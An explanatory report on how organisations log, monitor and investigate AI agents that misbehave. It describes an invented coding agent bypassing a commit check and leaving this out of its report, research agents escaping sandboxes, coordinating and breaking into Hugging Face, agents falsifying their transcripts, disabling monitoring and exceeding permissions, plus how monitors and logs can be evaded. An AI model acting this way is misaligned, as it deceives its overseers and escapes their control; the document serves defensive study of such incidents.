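# How organisations prepare to investigate misbehaviour by AI agents

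## What it means to investigate an AI agent's misbehaviour

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions such as running commands, editing files, making purchases and sending requests to other computers, as well as produce text. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and compile research. AI laboratories also run them on their own code and in their own tests, often using unreleased models, a practice known as internal deployment. Some agents have broken their users' rules, hidden what they did, or got into systems that nobody meant them to access. Investigating such a case means establishing what the agent did, how far the effects reached and why it acted as it did. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that aviation, healthcare and industry already have formal systems for learning from accidents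 and near-misses. Such systems are only beginning to appear for agents.

### One run, and the words for its parts

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add an automatic check to a software project and to commit one small new file, that is, save it to the project's shared history. The check should inspect the code at every commit and block the commit if it finds errors. The agent installs the check and tries to commit the file, but the check blocks it because the project already contains 340 errors unrelated to the file. The agent then writes that fixing them all would take very long and that the user mainly wants the file in place. It repeats the commit with an option that skips the check. This works, and the agent tells the user that the check is installed and the file committed.

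Each command the agent requested is a tool call. The passage it wrote before skipping the check is its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. The transcript is the record of the whole run: the instructions, the reasoning where it is available, the tool calls and their results. Everything in the agent's closing message was true, but a user who read only that message would not learn that the agent had skipped the check.

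The run is invented, but *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a test with nearly the same set-up. In that test, the model Kimi K2 Thinking worked around the blocked commit in 13% of runs.

### Noticing, containing, finding out

Monitoring only identifies runs that somebody should look at. A rule that searches transcripts for the skip option would flag the invented run, and a second model that reads what agents do might flag it too.

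Incident response begins with containment. Someone reverses the commit, removes the agent's ability to skip checks, perhaps halts other agents with the same instructions, and gets the project back to normal. They can do all this without understanding much about what happened. Investigation means finding out whether this was the only check the agent skipped, whether other agents have been doing the same for weeks, and whether the model believed the user would be happy with the shortcut or expected an objection and went ahead anyway.

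Containment and investigation can conflict. The quickest way to make a compromised machine safe is often to wipe it, which also destroys the evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore recommends preserving evidence first, before a favoured explanation becomes the official one, and advises responders to keep their observations separate from their interpretations. It also recommends pausing access to the model where they can, so following the advice does not require leaving a dangerous agent running.

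The largest publicly documented case so far arose in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked with reduced safeguards inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and away from one another. Most ran on a research model that the company did not intend to release. From 8 July they reached the internet anyway and exchanged notes on an improvised message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked on OpenAI's premises on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly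 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May. On 19 July the company received an alert about odd activity on its own systems, and it found the connection to Hugging Face the next day and made it public on 21 July. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In November California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

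### Misalignment or mistake

OpenAI first thought the break-in was a security problem, but its view later changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The fix depends on which description is right. Closing the vulnerability the agents used is enough if that was the whole problem, but it helps much less if the next agents look for another one.

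Misalignment here means that an agent knowingly acts against what its user or developer intended, while a mistake means that it causes harm without realising it. The distinction comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* shows why the distinction matters, using the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will get around the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive.

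In the transcript of the invented run, the remark that fixing the errors would take very long looks like an excuse, but the remark about what the user mainly wants looks like an honest misreading. Real cases can be even less clear. OpenAI recounts that one agent in the July incident wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. It had known a few minutes earlier that it was acting against OpenAI's intentions, but no one can say with much confidence whether it still knew this when it resumed.

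What the agent knew is also only part of the explanation. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents to how developers built the system, to the circumstances of the task, and to errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. (They use these mental terms for analysis, without assuming a human-like mind.) The skipped check could have had all three kinds of cause: training that rewarded finished tasks, an instruction that didn't mention old errors, and a misjudgement of what the user would accept. The model's developer would have to address the training, while the user could fix the instruction in a minute.

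### How agent incidents differ from bugs and break-ins

Organisations already know how to debug software and trace human intruders, and much of that knowledge also applies to investigating agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. It concedes that the traits that distinguish agents are not strictly unique to them, only much more pronounced. The paper relies on expert judgement and concerns agents under attack more than agents that misbehave unprompted, but the July incident supports much of what it says.

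Programmers usually investigate a bug by rerunning the program with the same input, but an agent may act differently the second time, because a model's output involves chance and the websites and services the agent used may have changed. If the workaround appears in 13% of runs, as in the Kimi test, an investigator who reruns the task five times has an even chance of never seeing it, and needs 22 independent reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume that the investigator can restore the original conditions, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls "far from given". The organisation must at least have kept the transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Testing beforehand may not help much either, because agents assemble tools and data as they go, and the combination that led to the incident may never have existed before.

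Unlike an intruder, an agent may already have the access it misuses. The agent in the invented run had permission to commit code and, it turned out, to skip the check. When OpenAI's agents first built a message board, in May 2026, they used shared credentials that the company had issued for fetching software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited no flaw. An alarm for unauthorised access would not detect this kind of misuse. Investigators also need to know in whose name an agent acted, because it may use its user's identity and access or its own. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to be able to tell which it used for each tool call.

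Human intruders also work in teams, but an organisation can start thousands of copies of an agent in an afternoon. If the copies can exchange messages, they may divide up work and take on one another's goals, as OpenAI's did. A single transcript then records only part of what happened, and that part may look harmless by itself. Putting the parts in order also takes effort, because the clocks of systems running in parallel can differ.

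The record of an agent's actions may be unreliable. An agent with enough access to the logging system can tamper with the record, much as human attackers delete logs. Some agents did this in July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small-scale trials, and where the agents gave a reason, it was to fool an automated scorer rather than a person.

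Despite these difficulties, investigators with access to the model have two advantages they would not have with a human suspect. They can often read the agent's reasoning from the time of the act, though Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action. They can also put the same model in a similar situation with one detail changed and see whether it behaves differently.

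### What a developer can examine, and what a deployer can

The developer is the company that trained the model, and the deployer is the company that uses it. One company may be both, as in internal deployment. When a deployer buys access to another company's model, the evidence is split between them roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Developer | Company that only deploys the model |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tool calls and results | Whatever it retains from customers' use | Everything it chose to log |
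| Chain of thought | Full text, if retained | What the developer passes on |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Can study the internals and rerun the exact version | Can rerun the model while the developer still offers that version |
| Training history | Data, methods and records of changes | Published documentation |
| Permissions granted, and the state of the systems affected | Little, unless the customer shares it | Direct access to its own systems |

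A deployer that runs an openly published model on its own machines is better off, since it has the weights and the full reasoning, but it still lacks most of the training history. That history can contain evidence that a customer could not find even with perfect logs. For example, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to its research model and found that agents had probed their environment and sent each other unauthorised messages increasingly often as training went on.

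Ezell and colleagues' analysis of EchoLeak shows how a lack of access limits an investigation. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by hiding instructions in an email. Ezell and colleagues could describe the attack from public information, but could not explain why it worked on the model. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the detailed logs and the model's reasoning to determine which happened, and Microsoft's public advisories included neither.

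Hugging Face had even less information in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the timeline in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, without knowing which model had been acting. Combining Hugging Face's records with OpenAI's linked the agents to the incident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in its own response. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had anticipated that evidence might be divided in this way, with a deployer's logs perhaps better at showing how a tool affects an agent's behaviour and the tool provider's logs better at showing what the tool did.

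The developer of a model may also be unable to explain its misbehaviour. By late July OpenAI had locked away the research model's weights and stopped running it, which was a sensible way to contain it. Wijk and colleagues could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning, but they could not query the model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not do so either. This ruled out the most direct way to test an explanation.

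Companies that only deploy agents have reason to care about this, because agents also misbehave outside laboratories. Anthropic (2026) cites an agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives a model broad permissions and tools for personal use. After a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected the agent's code, it published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind.

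The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies defied what their users wanted, escaped from tests or fabricated results. According to the article, METR wants the companies to keep a systematic record of such cases and investigate the worst in depth. The proposal discussed here covers deployers as well as developers. An organisation that runs agents should build the capacity to investigate them now, and use it on real cases while most are still minor.

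## Recording what agents do and keeping the records in one place

Much of the evidence about an agent's run disappears soon after the run ends. A web page the agent read may change, and the next task may overwrite its working files. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a hostile instruction may have existed only in the text the model was processing. An organisation therefore has to decide before anything goes wrong what to record, where to store the records and how long to keep them.

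### What to record

Ezell and colleagues divide the useful evidence into activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about tools. They also match each item to the kinds of cause it can reveal. For example, information about tools mainly helps explain the circumstances of a task, while the model's reasoning and actions can reveal any kind of cause, including flaws in how developers built the system. The table lists each item with a question it can help answer.

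| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Did the standing instructions encourage the behaviour? |
| User prompts | What did the user ask for, and was it clear? |
| Outside information, such as web pages and emails | Did something the agent read mislead it or give it hostile instructions? |
| Logs of the scaffolding (the software that handles the model's inputs and outputs) | Did a filter fail, or did an error message never reach the model? |
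| The model's reasoning | What was the agent trying to do, and did it notice the rule it broke? |
| Responses and actions | What exactly did it do? |
| Timestamps and identifiers for users, sessions and components | When did each step happen, and in whose run? |
| System documentation and change logs | Did the behaviour begin after an update? |
| System artefacts, such as the scaffolding code | Does the fault lie in the code around the model? |
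| Model version, random seed and other settings | Can anyone recreate the same conditions? |
| Access to the model and system | Does the model do it again under test? |
| Each tool's name, version, instructions and permitted actions | What could the agent do with the tool, and what guidance did it have? |
| How the agent gained access to the tool | Did it use the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created? |
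| Data the tool held about the user | Did personal settings or history affect the result? |
| The tool's state before and after, and any errors | What changed, and did a failure push the agent towards a workaround? |

Much of this material is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what an organisation reports from what it retains. An incident report can contain the model version, descriptions of the tools and a redacted log. The organisation keeps the complete inputs and outputs of every component and makes them available to investigators on request.

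The record of actions needs the most detail. In the invented case of the skipped check, a log entry that recorded only "commit" and not the skip option would look like any other commit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action the agent requested but not the values that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email.

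To find out later who approved an action, an investigator also needs a record from a system the agent doesn't control, with the approver's name, the time and the exact action approved. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The firm has a separate authorisation server that issues permissions, and the server's complete log contains no permission to send that file to that recipient. The click shows only that the chat software recorded a confirmation under somebody's account.

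Ezell and colleagues say little about agents that give work to other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every request one agent makes to another, with the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation it used, the time and the outcome. Its sample format also includes one identifier for the whole job and another for the task the request came from. With both identifiers, an investigator can trace a deleted file, for example, back through the chain of agents to the person who started the job.

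The organisation should also save a snapshot of the files at the start of a run. In the case of the skipped check, an investigator would use it to confirm that the 340 errors were there before the run. Pustozerova and colleagues would also record how much autonomy the agent had at the time, since one user may approve every step while another lets the agent run unattended. The organisation also needs the logs of its networks and sign-in systems, which record connections and account use whether or not they appear in the transcript.

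### What one store makes possible

These records usually sit in different places. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories, where data about the agents' actions is spread across several parties that do not share it. Centralised logging can bring together all the records the organisation controls, but it can't make an outside supplier hand over its own.

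Suppose a company discovers one of its access tokens in a public file. The token lets software publish to the company's package registry, and five teams run agents that could have used it. The head of security asks which agents used the token in the last 90 days.

If logs are scattered across five teams, an investigator tracing the use of a registry token has to write to each team. Two teams search their transcripts by hand and find four runs that used the token. The third deletes transcripts after 30 days. The fourth has kept everything, but its software replaces anything resembling a password with asterisks, so a search for the token finds nothing. The fifth runs its agents on engineers' laptops, and someone has since wiped one laptop. The registry's log lists 212 uses of the token, all under the same account name. After a week, the investigator can identify four runs but can't say who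 or what was responsible for most of the 212 uses.

A central store records each tool call with its time, a run identifier, the user's name and a fingerprint of the credential. The investigator searches for the fingerprint over 90 days and groups the results by run. Within minutes she learns that 31 runs by two teams account for 209 of the credential's 212 uses. The other three match no run. An outsider may have found the credential, an employee may have used it by hand, or an agent may have acted without leaving a record. She can now focus on those three uses, which she could not have picked out from the scattered logs.

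The quick answer is possible only if all five teams already send their records in the same format and each request includes the run's identifier, which lets investigators match the registry's entries to transcripts. Giving each run its own credential also helps, because a search for a shared one, like those behind the first message board at OpenAI, returns every agent that had it.

The same store lets an investigator move from a transcript to the systems the agent touched. The software company Elastic, which sells such a store, gives the example of someone who creates an access key for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, just after a suspicious sign-in. Both events appear on one timeline, so an analyst does not have to spot them in two separate programs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) calls for one recoverable chain from the user's request through data, reasoning,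 tool calls and approvals to the final action. It notes that rules for vehicle software already require that kind of traceability.

Investigators can also search for other runs with the same behaviour. If one team finds that an agent skipped a check, a single query for the option that skips it shows how often this happened and whether it began with a new model version.

Sending records to a central store also puts a copy out of the agent's reach, but they have to be sent as the agent works. If they leave the machine only at the end of the run, an agent that gains control of the machine can alter them first.

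### What protects the record, and what the protection proves

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so investigators need to know how far they can trust a record. Append-only storage accepts new entries and prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones for a set period. This protects entries once they arrive, but it doesn't stop an agent's machine from sending false ones.

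Permissions determine who can get round the storage rules, so the agent's account should be able to add entries but not read or delete them, and the people who run the agents should not administer the store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log can reveal tampering, but if the agents' operator also controls the log, anyone who relies on it still has to trust that operator.

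A hash chain makes later changes to records visible. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each entry's hash depends on the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its contents. Anyone who edits entry 40 must therefore recompute its hash and every later one to hide the change, which an intruder with full control of the database can do. The operator regularly copies the latest hash to a place the intruder can't change, such as locked cloud storage, so that a rewritten chain will not match the copy.

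None of this shows that the record was true or complete to begin with. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to one harness, the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its tool calls and normally writes the transcript. They then made the harness falsify its record while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

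Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model requests several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the 28 runs that Dai and colleagues carried out with one model, the transcript looked orderly but left out replies that SWE-agent had rejected for this or one other reason.

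Reading records more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, judging by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

A second log, kept by the test environment rather than the harness, gave far better results. It recorded what passed between the harness and the model, and comparing it with the transcript showed which entries had been left out of the transcript and which had been made up. On one set of runs, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks took at most seven minutes and the researchers made the alterations themselves, so a capable agent trying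 to avoid both logs might be harder to catch. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, so an organisation that wants a second log will probably have to add it.

Zhao proves that some claims about what an agent did can't be established from the agent's own log alone. Suppose the log contains two emails, both sent with permission. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without permission and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which happened. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature covers the same two entries.

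One authentic entry is enough to show that an agent used the leaked token. To show that no agent used it, the investigator needs an independent record that would have captured every use, such as the registry's log. Even a good independent record covers only what passes through the system that keeps it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet from sandboxes meant to prevent that.

Missing records call for similar caution. In another part of Zhao's example, no matching permission can be found for an email, but a storage migration has destroyed the authorisation server's log for that hour. Zhao would leave open whether the email was permitted and report the lost log as a separate failure. Reporting a broken rule would be a mistake, because the permission may have existed.

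### How long to keep it

Organisations need to retain records of what agents do because they may not think to search them until long after an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment at an outside partner had left a connection open.

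The earliest of these incidents dates from April and took between 85 and 114 days to find, depending on the day it happened, which Anthropic doesn't give. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three victim organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything, so the victims would not have warned it sooner.

Many retention periods are shorter than that. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Those rules applied to customers, and Anthropic clearly kept the transcripts of its own tests for longer. A company that applied a 30-day limit to its own agents would have lost everything from before 24 June. A 90-day limit would have preserved only the runs from 25 April onwards, whereas six months would have covered the whole period.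 The two-year rule would not have helped, because it applies only after somebody has noticed the problem. Ezell and colleagues generally advise storing complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation requires, which has the same weakness. They also suggest longer storage from the outset where incidents are more likely or could be more serious.

Srikumar and Nguyen object that logging every reasoning step and tool call is impractical at scale. They want companies to record more where the risk is higher, and they point to network security, where operators may log only one packet in a thousand. But sampling can miss rare incidents, as the Anthropic case shows. The company reviewed 141,006 runs, and only six were involved in the incidents. If it had kept one run in a thousand at random, it would have had about a 0.6% chance of keeping any of those six.

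Recording according to risk makes more sense than sampling at random, but the organisation must know where the risk is. Anthropic concedes that a test containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. Anthropic could find the incidents in July because it had kept many more transcripts than it had reviewed.

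In another case, old transcripts let Anthropic check for misuse in chats that had run without bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which was still open when Anthropic published a risk report in February. A later search of the transcripts flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

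Six months seems a sensible minimum for keeping complete transcripts from agents that act on real systems. Organisations can keep a smaller record of times, run identifiers, tools and credential fingerprints for longer, since it takes up little space and contains less private material. Once they discover an incident, they should stop automatically deleting anything that might be connected with it.

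### What law and standards require

Article 19 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that writes code for its own company will often fall outside that class. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

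The Act sets few requirements for what those logs must contain. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, finds that the Act sets minimum contents for only one Annex III category, remote biometric identification. The European Commission's request for a logging standard adds no detail and refers back to Article 12, the Act's own article on logging. Mahale also notes that providers must keep the technical description of a system for ten years, 20 times as long as the minimum for records of what the system did. One duty already applies. Since 2 August 2026, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate it, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The Act doesn't specify which records the investigation should use.

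*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, in which regulators and standards bodies are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. It cites Chinese guidance that requires operators to log system and user activity, and separate Chinese recommendations for OpenClaw that call for a complete log audit mechanism. The rules may be heading that way, but the AI Act does not currently go that far. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering.

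The technical standards were still unfinished in September 2026. According to Zhao, the European logging standard was awaiting approval and an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. A draft from the US standards agency NIST covered the documentation of datasets and models but left that of whole systems to future work. The IETF draft with the seven minimum fields requires tamper-evident records. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes another IETF draft, which defines a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures. Neither IETF draft creates a legal duty.

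*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes two requirements from the AI verification standard of OWASP, a security organisation. The first is to log AI interactions with the context of each session. The second is to record security-critical actions that an agent takes on its own initiative, including who approved them, when, with what parameters and with what result. Together with the list from Ezell and colleagues, these requirements are enough for an organisation to design a log now, without waiting for lawyers or standards committees.

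### Privacy, secrets and access

An agent that works for someone can often read whatever that person can, so its transcripts may contain a customer's medical question or an employee's private messages. They also show how employees work, and a manager could be tempted to use them in performance reviews. Pustozerova and colleagues acknowledge that extensive logging conflicts with the legal principle of collecting as little personal data as possible, and that nobody has studied the trade-off in depth.

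The objection is a good reason to restrict the store, but investigators still need records when an agent leaks the customer's medical question. Srikumar and Nguyen want privacy rules built into the log format from the start, covering what goes in, who may read it and for how long. The rules should state what the store is for and forbid using it for performance reviews. They should also set levels of access. People who watch for unusual activity may need only times, tool names and run identifiers. A reviewer with an open case can read the redacted transcript. Only a few named investigators should see the complete text, with a colleague's approval and for a limited time.

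Every search of the records should be recorded in a log that the person searching can't edit. Otherwise nobody can check whether the rules are being followed, and an investigator who looks up a former partner's chats probably won't be caught.

An organisation can delete old messages without breaking a hash chain. The *aiAuthZ* system calculates its hashes from a fingerprint of each message and stores the encrypted message separately. When the retention period ends, it erases the message and keeps the fingerprint, so the chain still passes verification. The organisation can then prove that an agent took a decision at a certain time without keeping the private text. If a message is short or predictable, someone who guesses the text may be able to confirm the guess from its fingerprint. Making the fingerprint with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

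Some customers insist on contracts with zero data retention, under which the AI developer analyses prompts and responses and then discards them. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that developers limit which customers qualify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a compromise. The activity data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Any alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic reads them. This preserves the evidence, but the customer must employ people to deal with the alerts, and Anthropic can't search across customers for the same behaviour. A company that deploys agents but doesn't develop them should in any case check that its contract allows it to keep its own copy of the records.

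A central store also collects secrets, because agents read passwords and access keys as they work and these end up in the transcripts. An intruder who got into the store could take them all. The best protection is to replace each secret with a keyed fingerprint before the records reach the store. The head of security can still search for the leaked token, because the same token always produces the same fingerprint, but a thief can't use the fingerprint to log in. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, so access to the store still needs to be limited. After its incidents, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems containing customer data or model weights. Most of that work predated July. The same approach suits a log store, with investigators receiving access for a case and losing it when the case closes.

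Agents should not be able to read the store. An agent with access could find credentials that redaction had missed, or learn which behaviour had attracted attention. Agents that could both read and write to the store could also use it to exchange messages, much as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised board.

A complete ban would be awkward, because organisations increasingly need AI models to search through this much text. An investigating agent can work on a read-only copy limited to one case, in an environment with no outside connection, and with its own searches logged. Its developers also have to assume that some of the text is hostile, because a transcript may contain the instructions that made the original agent misbehave, and the investigating agent will read them too.

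## Monitoring: from an automatic flag to a human reviewer

An organisation that keeps complete transcripts soon has more text than its staff can read. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from Anthropic's published figures that agents on its most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them. Software filters the transcripts first, so a serious case reaches a person only if every earlier stage passes it on.

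Organisations usually start by choosing which activity to cover. They then run filters that need little compute over it and have a model read what remains. They assign each case a severity, send the worst cases to a reviewer, record the verdict and use it to correct the monitor.

### Choosing what to cover

A monitor can only flag the runs it reads. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, lists how much of Anthropic's internal traffic goes to two monitors. One reads only what the model wrote, and the other also reads the prompt.

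| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolding | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
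| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened on the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. If a run makes 500 requests, a monitor that samples individual requests at that rate has a 63% chance of reading at least one, but the one it reads may be harmless.

Some agents aren't monitored at all. The post describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster while nobody was logging the employee's AI use. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the problem from the deletion. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

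Pistillo and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Monitoring should therefore be on by default and run on infrastructure that agents have no permission to change. An organisation can look for gaps by comparing the number of runs it pays for with the number its monitor has read.

### Filters, and the model that reads

A fixed rule searches for one thing, such as the option that skips a commit check or a connection to an unfamiliar address. Rules need the least computing power of any filter, so little that an organisation can run them on everything, but they find only what somebody thought of in advance. An organisation that uses them to discard runs should still pass on a random sample of the discarded runs to learn what the rules miss.

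A model then reads what remains and judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. In the invented run described at the start, it could detect that the agent's closing message didn't mention the skipped check, which a search for a fixed phrase would miss.

The organisation has to decide how much information the monitor gets. Tool calls and results show what the agent did, and the user's request shows whether anyone had authorised it. The chain of thought may show intent. OpenAI found that when agents in the July incident tampered with their transcripts, they wrote about it openly in their reasoning. None of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors used, which is a good reason to connect monitors to the protected store instead of the agent's own copy of the transcript.

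The chain of thought can also mislead a monitor, since monitors, like people, can be swayed by a plausible excuse. In some tests, monitors that saw less of a run caught more sabotage. One compromise is to have the monitor read each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and keep the run if either reading produces a flag. This takes more compute and produces more false alarms.

A weak monitor may not follow what a stronger agent is doing, but a monitor as capable as the agent is often a closely related model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share the blind spots of the agents they oversee, or even collude with them. Using two monitors built on different models offers some protection.

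Either could miss an incident spread over hundreds of runs if it reads them one at a time. Another check should compare runs and look for agents that suddenly start using the same credential or contacting the same address.

### During the run or after it

A monitor can examine an action before the agent carries it out. While its cybersecurity tests were paused this summer, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a model that sorts activity into categories, to detect agents that aggressively probe their test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get internet access. When the classifier detects this behaviour, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

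Such a check can prevent damage, but it delays the agent, and every false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Offline monitoring avoids both problems and leaves time for a more thorough reading, but the agent keeps working in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after the review began.

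Most organisations will want both blocking and offline monitoring. Actions that are hard to reverse or that affect outsiders, such as deleting data or publishing software, justify a check beforehand, and offline monitoring can cover the rest. Blocked actions belong in the review queue too, because blocking monitors generally stop one action at a time and the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

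### Severity, review and verdict

The monitor gives each flagged run a category, such as deception or unauthorised access, and a severity. Severity levels are most useful if each one determines who must review the case and how soon. If an agent skips a single check, the review might wait a week. If it switches the check off for the whole project, the case might need attention the same day. An escape from a sandbox should go straight to the incident team, which may have a duty to pause the activity.

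The reviewer needs the user's request, the flagged passage, the steps around it and a link to the complete transcript. A summary by the monitor saves time, but it can omit an important step, so the reviewer should check it against the transcript before closing the case.

The verdict should distinguish misalignment from mistakes, authorised actions and deliberate tests, and should allow for cases the reviewer can't decide. It should also include the reason and the version of the monitor. If reviewers keep dismissing the same kind of false alarm, someone can narrow the rule or clarify the monitor's instructions, and should then run the new version on past cases to check that it still catches the real ones.

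Organisations need to log flags separately from any system that acts on them, so that switching off that system does not also stop the logging. The Next Web reports that the setting that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors' chats also switched off the logging of flags. The same fault in a system that monitors agents could hide their misbehaviour.

### OpenAI's coding monitor and the gap in July

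In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from the monitoring of its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review the full conversation, including the chain of thought, within 30 minutes of the end of each session.

No real conversation received the highest severity rating, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 received a moderate rating. Many of these came from staff testing the system, though Tarre gives no exact number. Members of OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the alerts.

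In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it before settling on a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI concluded that its own instructions had encouraged these attempts and rewrote them. Similar cases became rarer but did not stop.

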